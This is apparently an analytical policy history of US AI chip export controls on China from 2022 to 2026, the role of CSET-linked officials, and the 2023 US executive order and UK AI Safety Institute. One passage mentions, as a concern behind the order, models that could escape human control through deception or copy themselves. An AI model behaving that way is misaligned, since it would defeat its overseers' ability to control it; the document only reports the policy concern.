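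The White House still needed the Commerce Department, which writes export rules. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned towards the Treasury's view, but Estevez, whom she had chosen to run the bureau responsible, had spent most of a 36-year career at the Pentagon. He told CNAS that he did not balance trade against national security. Estevez presented the rules as part of a review of China policy he had announced to Congress in July 2022. The NSC plan was at least six months older than that announcement, so the bureau was probably finishing work the NSC had begun.

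By summer 2022 Nvidia was about to start full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were going slowly. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The full rules followed six weeks later.

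Very little of this happened in public. Officials kept the scale of the plan quiet so that China would not learn of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Chivvis describes heavy lobbying by chip companies before the decision, while The Wire China reports that the rules surprised Nvidia. Both could be true if the companies knew that controls were coming but not how broad they would be.

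### What else could explain the rules

In 2018, a year before CSET opened, American officials persuaded the Dutch government not to license sales of ASML's most advanced machines to Chinese factories. The claim that CSET originated the policy of denying China chipmaking tools therefore fails a hoop test, since it can be true only if nobody in government had already adopted the idea. Khan and Flynn themselves praised the Dutch for refusing a licence. Other think tanks were also working on the subject. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank, rejected controls by the United States alone and wanted a joint approach with other countries that could make chips.

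The first Trump administration also supplied the legal method. It had used export controls against Huawei, and the October rules applied a similar method to all of China. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes how the administration tried to cut off Huawei's chip supply. The first attempt, in 2019, worked badly because Huawei could buy from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, and it also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. McGuire told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown that the United States "had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

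Chinese military use of chips explains why the rules covered the whole country. The United States had tried for years to allow chip sales to Chinese companies while refusing the armed forces. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling Xeon chips to military supercomputer centres, but Allen writes that the centres bought them through shell companies. Flynn concluded from the limits on Xeon sales that a ban makes China build its own chips, whereas Allen concluded that a partial ban doesn't work. If Allen is right, Khan and Flynn's plan to sell chips only to peaceful users was unworkable. But the problem was several years old by 2022, so it can't explain the timing of the controls.

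The general turn against China also made the decision politically safer. In early 2021, an opinion piece in The Nation, *Cold War Nostalgia Fuels a Dangerous New Anti-China Consensus*, criticised the elites of both parties for treating China as the country's main foreign enemy. Republicans in Congress welcomed the October rules and asked for more. But hostility to China could have led to several different policies. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, found three camps in the debate over tools. One favoured no restrictions, another a balanced approach, and the third a full separation of the two countries' technology.

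The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause explains. "Content" means the choice to control chips, tools, parts and US persons together, and "breadth" means the decision to cover all of China.

| Cause | Content | Timing | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC | Much | Little | Some |
| Chinese military use | Some | Little | Much |
| Bipartisan hostility to China | Little | Some | Some |
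| The H100 and the Taiwan crisis | Little | Much | Little |
| Officials from CSET and the commission | Much | Some | Much |

The last row has "some" under timing because a plan already existed when the Taiwan crisis came. Only 66 days passed between Pelosi's visit and the rules, too little time to design such complicated controls from scratch. This roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. But one former official told The Wire China that the steps were already well under way, so the crisis probably brought the rules forward by weeks or months.

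### Were officials thinking about AGI?

The official reasons did not include AGI. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) named weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Three weeks after the announcement, Estevez talked about radar, sensors, precision-guided weapons and the AI that China was already using to suppress its own people.

Chhabra gave a different emphasis in September 2025, when he said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. He said it was easier to explain to people that weapons designers and nuclear modellers used the chips. They did use them, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

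Chivvis supports him. The NSC team assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would make a large difference later. The team also had informal contacts at the leading AI companies. If this is right, the officials took language models seriously before ChatGPT made them famous.

The evidence that Biden officials were thinking about AGI in particular is weaker. Chivvis writes that they saw restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI, but the footnote cites a White House summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping and a consultancy's explanation of AGI, not an interview. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a second-hand summary, reports that Sullivan ran a simulation of an AI arms race in 2022 that included the possible arrival of AGI. The results are classified. Even if the report is accurate, the simulation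 would not necessarily mean that officials expected AGI, because governments rehearse many events that they think unlikely.

Chhabra's recollection also calls for some caution. By 2025 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which builds language models and favours strict chip controls, and it is flattering to remember having predicted something early. The design of the rules doesn't settle the matter, because fast connections between chips are useful both for training AI and for the supercomputers that simulate weapons.

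Most likely, a few well-placed officials expected AI to become very powerful and wanted the United States to have more of it than China. Open Philanthropy also worried about people losing control of AI systems, but none of these officials described the controls as a way to prevent that. On 16 September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Richard Danzig, whose work Open Philanthropy had paid to promote, had warned against equating superiority with security.

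### The charge of starting a new cold war

Critics on the left attributed the controls to the effective altruism movement. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argued that public documents showed that longtermists were "key players" in the decision. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, claiming that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

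Jacobin was right that officials who had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, held the relevant posts and pushed for the policy. Its use of "cold war" was not much of an exaggeration either. Ten days after the announcement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the post-Cold War world had ended and that technology was at the heart of the competition over what would replace it.

The claim that CSET directed the policy is much weaker. The administration's approach to AI chips differed from the plan CSET had published. The Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting the controls, and Sullivan and Biden were not longtermists following a think tank's instructions. Working at CSET didn't make someone a longtermist either, since most of its staff did not share Helen Toner's background in AI safety.

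Effective altruists discussed the Jacobin article on their forum. The post that introduced it, *Linkpost Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, pointed out that the movement wants both to make AI safe and to prevent a war between the great powers, and that the chip controls might bring these aims into conflict. One commenter disputed the article's treatment of Eric Schmidt as a longtermist, since many people worry about AI without being longtermists.

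Jacobin's better point is that people whose institution depended on one donor's money helped make a major foreign policy decision in near secrecy, which weakened accountability. Secrecy is normal for export controls, and these officials answered to an elected president. But voters had little chance to learn what the officials believed about the future of AI, and one official has since said that the public explanation was chosen partly because it was easy to understand.

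### How much difference did CSET make?

The officials seem to have shaped the rules more than the documents did. If the papers had been decisive, the rules would probably have cut off tools and left most chips on sale. The commission's report was also out of date by October 2022, because it had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China, which Sullivan had just called insufficient. The policy followed what these officials thought in 2021 and 2022, when they had classified information and lawyers who knew how much the law allowed, and had to persuade a president. Secrecy also increased the officials' influence, since few outsiders could comment on a rule they had not seen.

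The research still had some use. The Treasury's main argument was that China would simply build its own industry. According to Chivvis, work by CSET and the commission showed that this would be very hard, because China lacked the expertise to make the tools. The research presumably also helped Khan, who had written about chips in detail, get his job.

It is harder to say whether the officials were necessary. Controls on tools would probably have come without anyone from CSET. The Trump administration had already started on them, the commission had recommended export controls, and the group had instructions to work on tools before Biden took office. Whoever gave those instructions already wanted controls like these, and may have hired people from CSET for that reason.

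The ban on AI chips is a better candidate for a decision that depended on Chhabra and his colleagues. The plan at first covered only chipmaking tools, the economic departments resisted, and most politicians did not yet care about language models. Without Chhabra and his colleagues, the administration might well have restricted only the tools in 2022 and left the chips until ChatGPT had made their importance obvious. But McGuire would still have been available, and the Pentagon would still have wanted a ban. The ban may therefore have come only a year or so later, though Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s in the meantime.

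CSET was only partly responsible for that difference, since Matheny, for example, could probably have had a senior post anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the 2022 chip ban depended on the former CSET staff, and a 40% chance that without CSET too few of them would have been in the White House to achieve it. The chance that the ban depended on CSET is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Both inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks the Pentagon would have secured the ban anyway might put the result at 5%. Either figure is very high for a single grantee's effect on a decision of this size.

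The best evidence on the first guess would be the drafts of the NSC's 2021 strategy paper, which might show who first proposed adding AI chips to the plan and whether another department had asked for it. If Khan or Chhabra proposed it and nobody else wanted it at the time, that would be close to conclusive evidence. CSET's claim to have changed the policy would be much weaker if the proposal came from the Pentagon.

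A high probability of influence would not show that the influence was good. Open Philanthropy had paid for expertise partly because it did not know which policies would help. The experts then chose a policy that people in the funder's own field disagreed about. Michael Aird used these controls to illustrate sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether an action does good or harm. Sheehan, who had warned against such broad bans, called the rules a bet that China could not build its own industry in time.

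## What happened to the chip controls after 2022

The policy that former CSET staff helped design was an agency rule, so any later administration could loosen it without asking Congress. Part of it has lasted through a change of party in the White House, and the ban on selling China the best chips was still in force in December 2026. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip as powerful as the one officials had hurried to stop in 2022. The people who fought that decision mostly worked in Congress, not in the agencies.

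### Closing the gaps, 2023 and 2024

The 2022 rules covered only chips that had both high processing power and fast links to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia used this gap by slowing the links on its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result to Chinese companies as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Large groups of these chips worked together less well than groups of the originals, but each chip could do nearly as much AI work.

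On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links. It now judged chips mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The limit of 4,800 matched the old one, since 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gives 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about half the limit but was still good at running already-trained models because of its fast memory.

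The scores below follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Score (limit 4,800) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Stopped in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Stopped in October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Stopped in 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Stopped in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Stopped in April 2025, licensed from August 2025 |
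| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licensed from December 2025 |

The gap affects how much credit the former CSET officials deserve. If they brought the chip ban forward by about a year, they gained the year in which Chinese companies could still buy the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. That model was the basis for R1, which made the company famous in January 2025. The ban therefore probably denied China less computing power in its first year than its designers hoped. But acting early gave them a rule they could amend, and fixing it took only one more year, after nearly two years spent producing the first version.

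Two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking tools, but Japan's controls didn't take effect until that July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese factories stocked up while they could, and in the first quarter of 2024 China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the US controls to 24 more kinds of tool and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 more organisations.

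Chhabra and some of the other original officials were still in the White House throughout this period. In January 2025, in their last days there, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to later changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule was the most ambitious of the controls but lasted the shortest time, probably in part because the officials who wrote it were no longer in government to defend it.

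### Nvidia's case and Nvidia's access

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls defeat their own purpose. In his view, Chinese customers who can buy American chips stay dependent on them, while a ban gives Chinese rivals such as Huawei a reason to improve. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. In 2025 Huang told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

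Khan and Flynn had made much the same argument at CSET in 2020, but as part of a plan that would also cut off China's supply of chipmaking tools.

Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024. Senator Jim Banks later accused the company of spending $5 million in 2025 to fight his GAIN AI Act (quoted in Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Companies don't have to report their spending bill by bill, so his figure is probably close to Nvidia's lobbying total for the year. Either way, it is a small sum. Open Philanthropy gave CSET 20 times as much, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from selling less advanced chips to China, or $5 million in under five hours.

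Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than the money. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licences. It later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Huang met Trump again in early December, and five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for a 25% share.

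The claim that Huang changed Trump's mind therefore passes a hoop test, since he had the opportunity both times. A good rival explanation is that Trump wanted a trade truce with China, which had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. Both explanations may be true, and Huang's argument would have been especially welcome to a president who already wanted a deal.

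The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 but more and faster memory. By late 2025 it was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, which were still barred from sale to China. The administration had in effect returned to the older policy of keeping China a generation or so behind, which Jake Sullivan had said in September 2022 was not enough.

### Nearly 900,000 chips approved, few delivered

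Staff expertise inside the Commerce Department did not stop the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the department approved licences for 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after the licences were granted.

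Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. The licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

One reason was that the Chinese government also wanted to limit Nvidia's sales, even after Nvidia had won the argument in Washington. In August it reportedly let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Those 20,000 chips are about 2% of the number licensed. The two companies had to keep most of the rest of their allowance outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under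 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

### Who defended the controls?

The officials who had designed the controls still had their expertise, but they no longer wrote the rules and had to defend the controls from outside government. Chhabra was at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or the tools to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chris McGuire had moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, where he published estimates of how far Huawei lagged behind Nvidia.

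Members of Congress had more power, but at first it wasn't enough. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for Nvidia's chips, and two of those American buyers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, supported it. But Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing, and negotiators dropped it from the bill that December.

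Its supporters tried again with three bills, whose contents Faisal describes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, championed by Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
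- The MATCH Act would restrict ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China, giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The MATCH Act is the closest of the three to what Flynn and Khan proposed in 2020, although they hoped to persuade the allies rather than give them a deadline.

Banks got his bill into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

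Then a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a business executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman) cites a Semafor report that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. In written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving the executive any confidential information and wrote that he had not believed she was a spy.

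Congress investigated Nvidia's business as well as the affair. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records on 19 November. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December and authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear two weeks later. Just before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add all three bills to the final defence bill. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not previously signalled support for them.

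This is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window. The bills were ready months before the scandal, so their sponsors could use it without having to start drafting in November. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, and a president who opposed similar limits a year earlier could still object. If the measures become law, they will be harder to undo than the 2022 rules, because a president who wants to sell Blackwell chips during the ban will need Congress to change the law.

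### The rule of November 2026

The administration also tightened the controls itself. Chinese companies could not import Blackwell chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026).

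A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,832, so about 760 of them would reach it, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

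The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights.

The Commerce Department released the rule three days after Huang resigned. Such a complicated rule takes longer than that to write, so the scandal can at most have sped it up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2022 the council had pushed for broad controls while the Treasury resisted them. The officials who won that dispute had all left office, which suggests that the case for restricting China's computing power no longer depended on them.

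### Have the controls held China back?

The best evidence that the controls have worked is how few AI chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 that year. The licences the United States issued the following winter and spring covered more than four times as many. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output for the year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that this figure would fall to 2% by 2027.

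These figures come from an official and a former official who both had policies to defend, and they count annual output, which excludes Huawei's stockpile. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for about a million of its best chips. If that is right, Huawei got as many processors from one enforcement failure as it would from five years of production at Kessler's rate.

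Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

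Chinese developers' plans are perhaps more informative than estimates of chip numbers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Huawei's chips were a good substitute for Nvidia's, Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a delay. But this is a forecast from unnamed sources about a total loss of access, and people close to a Chinese company may exaggerate the harm to get the rule changed.

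The same report shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the chip controls. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model before the rule could have had much effect. One of the report's sources blamed this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic's measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule could delay the model further, into 2027.

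The gap between American and Chinese models looks small given the large difference in chips. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, alarmed Silicon Valley. Critics of the controls can fairly say that four years of restrictions have not kept Chinese companies far behind, and may have led them to use limited computing power more efficiently.

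However, the models don't show what Chinese companies could have done with only Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips it could buy legally at the time, and if Kratsios is right, Moonshot also used Nvidia chips and distilled one of Anthropic's models. If the gap is small because of rented, smuggled or older American hardware, that is a better argument for closing loopholes than for dropping the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was his company's problem and that money had never been one.

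The critics' strongest evidence concerns the long run. James argues that the H200 arrived too late to win back the Chinese market because domestic chips had already taken it. Beijing's import limits are consistent with this, since a government that expected to depend on Nvidia indefinitely would have had little reason to restrict its chips. The ban has probably sped up China's own chip industry, as Treasury officials predicted in 2021.

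Both readings can be true because they cover different periods. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese AI developers so far while giving Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise have waited many years to win. The slowdown matters more if the most important advances in AI come within a few years, but a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could easily outweigh it if they come in the 2040s.

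### Safety or superiority?

Slowing China's AI industry does not necessarily make AI safer. CSET's funders wanted to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and export controls could help with that in two ways.

One way the controls could help is by buying time. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, American ones could spend some of those months on testing without losing their lead. A lead also weakens the objection that any safety law would hand victory to China. But an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. OpenAI gains little room to slow down from being ahead of Moonshot if Anthropic and Google are only weeks behind. The time would become useful if the government made all the American companies slow down together, or if they agreed to do so, but the export controls require neither.

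The controls could also help governments track who has the chips. The Chip Security Act would create records of where advanced chips are, and Huang says Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The November rule gives chip sellers and data centre operators a reason to check who their customers are. Sastry and colleagues had proposed an international register of chips for similar reasons, and inspectors could one day use such records to verify a treaty. This is the better of the two safety arguments, because it doesn't depend on which country is ahead. For now, though, the tracking would mostly cover chips abroad, while American companies train their most advanced models largely at home.

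The case that the controls serve superiority is simpler. Sullivan asked in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible". In 2026 Huang told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended controls on chipmaking tools as a way to keep the American lead. They disagreed about selling to China but shared the goal of staying ahead of it. People who favour superiority can also argue that it makes the world safer, because a democracy is more likely than the Chinese government to use powerful AI with restraint. But Richard Danzig warned that a race makes accidents more likely whoever wins it, and the controls have not calmed the race. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

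The pursuit of superiority explains more of what the government has done than concern about AI accidents does. A government concerned mainly with accidents would probably have offered to relax some controls in return for Chinese commitments on testing or monitoring advanced systems. The United States did trade access to chips in 2025, but according to Lutnick it did so to get magnets.

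## The 2023 US executive order and the UK's AI safety institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the chip controls, and within a year two governments had acted on advanced AI at home. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and three days later the British government launched an institute to test the most powerful models. Both governments drew on people who had worked on the subject for years. Those in Washington mostly wrote policy, and President Trump revoked the order within 15 months. The institute in London, where they mostly tested models, was still doing that work in December 2026.

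### What the order required

The full text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects from job training to housing discrimination. Its firmest requirement for AI companies was to report on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could, for example, escape human control through deception or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, including any on biological weapons, hacking and whether the model could copy itself.

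Nobody could measure such abilities before training a model, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. The duty applied above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

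Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. It covered plans as well as finished models, which meant officials would hear about a training run before it began, but the reporting section gave them no power to stop it.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for the national defence, so the White House did not have to ask Congress for a new law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the order overreached because earlier presidents had used the act to address shortages of physical goods, not to regulate a technology. No court settled the question before the order ended. A separate part of the order relied on the president's emergency economic powers. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud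 companies report foreign customers training large models.

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing models. It did not create the US AI Safety Institute, which the department announced two days later to do much of this work. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and he then founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine new models before release.

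### Ben Buchanan

The clearest link between capacity-building and the order is Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network (2024). Buchanan had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. The 2023 order, which he helped coordinate, based its reporting requirements for companies on computing power.

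According to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, joined the White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also allows non-profits to lend staff to agencies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of CSET.

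Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied to the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper accepted that a tie to CSET doesn't mean CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

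The order had sources other than Buchanan, and much of it had little to do with catastrophic risk. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, Buchanan described the order as a narrower and more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from October 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, has been among the sharpest critics of Open Philanthropy's network. The order's sections on hiring, housing and health care owe more to people like him than to CSET. The reporting duty, by contrast, looks like the work of people who had spent years thinking about advanced AI.

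### RAND's part

RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022, also worked on the reporting duty. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff, including Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and been especially involved in section 4, which contains the duty. Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions.

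The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a recommendation can take the form of a draft paragraph. Cruz added that the order contained all six policies that Alstott had recommended to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, and much of such a long document must already have existed by then, so he may have been recommending policies he knew were coming. Comparing the drafts with the final text would settle the matter, if anyone published them. Cruz asked for a detailed account of RAND's role, but he was not a neutral investigator. He presented the order as a scheme to censor Americans and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies.

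The order does not require licences for advanced AI, which RAND staff wanted, perhaps because the Defense Production Act could hardly support such a requirement or because the White House did not want one. In April 2023 Alstott had emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a rival group of funders, and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet because, as RAND later explained, it was unfinished. Matheny publicly recommended licensing to Congress.

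Open Philanthropy funded RAND at about the same time. Politico found that it gave $5.5 million for research on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, both for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. RAND replied that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations and that "strict guidelines" stop any funder from influencing its analysis. That may well be true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Open Philanthropy already knew Matheny's views and had backed him since 2019 because it trusted his judgement, so it could pay for him to hire more staff without needing to tell him what to recommend.

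Biden would almost certainly still have signed an order on AI in 2023 without RAND and Buchanan. The White House had already collected voluntary safety promises from leading companies, and the civil rights sections had their own supporters. It is less certain that the order would have included the reporting duty. OpenAI staff had helped write papers proposing something similar, so the idea would have reached officials anyway. But turning it into a legal requirement within months took people who knew both the technology and what the president could order without Congress.

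### Britain's taskforce

The British government changed direction faster. In March 2023 it published a plan for light regulation with no new regulator. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to help Britain build and use large AI models as well as make them safe. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job was testing models built by others for danger.

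In June they had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had written in the *Financial Times* that April that companies should slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". By his account, his department had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been working on a doctorate at Cambridge. Hogarth recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, joined the advisory board. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind. The taskforce also worked with outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety, to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million.

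The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

Critics thought that a small group had chosen the subject. That October, Politico wrote that researchers close to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other organisations told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, made a related point in London the same week,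 arguing that a faulty algorithm is an existential threat to an old man who loses his health care because of it.

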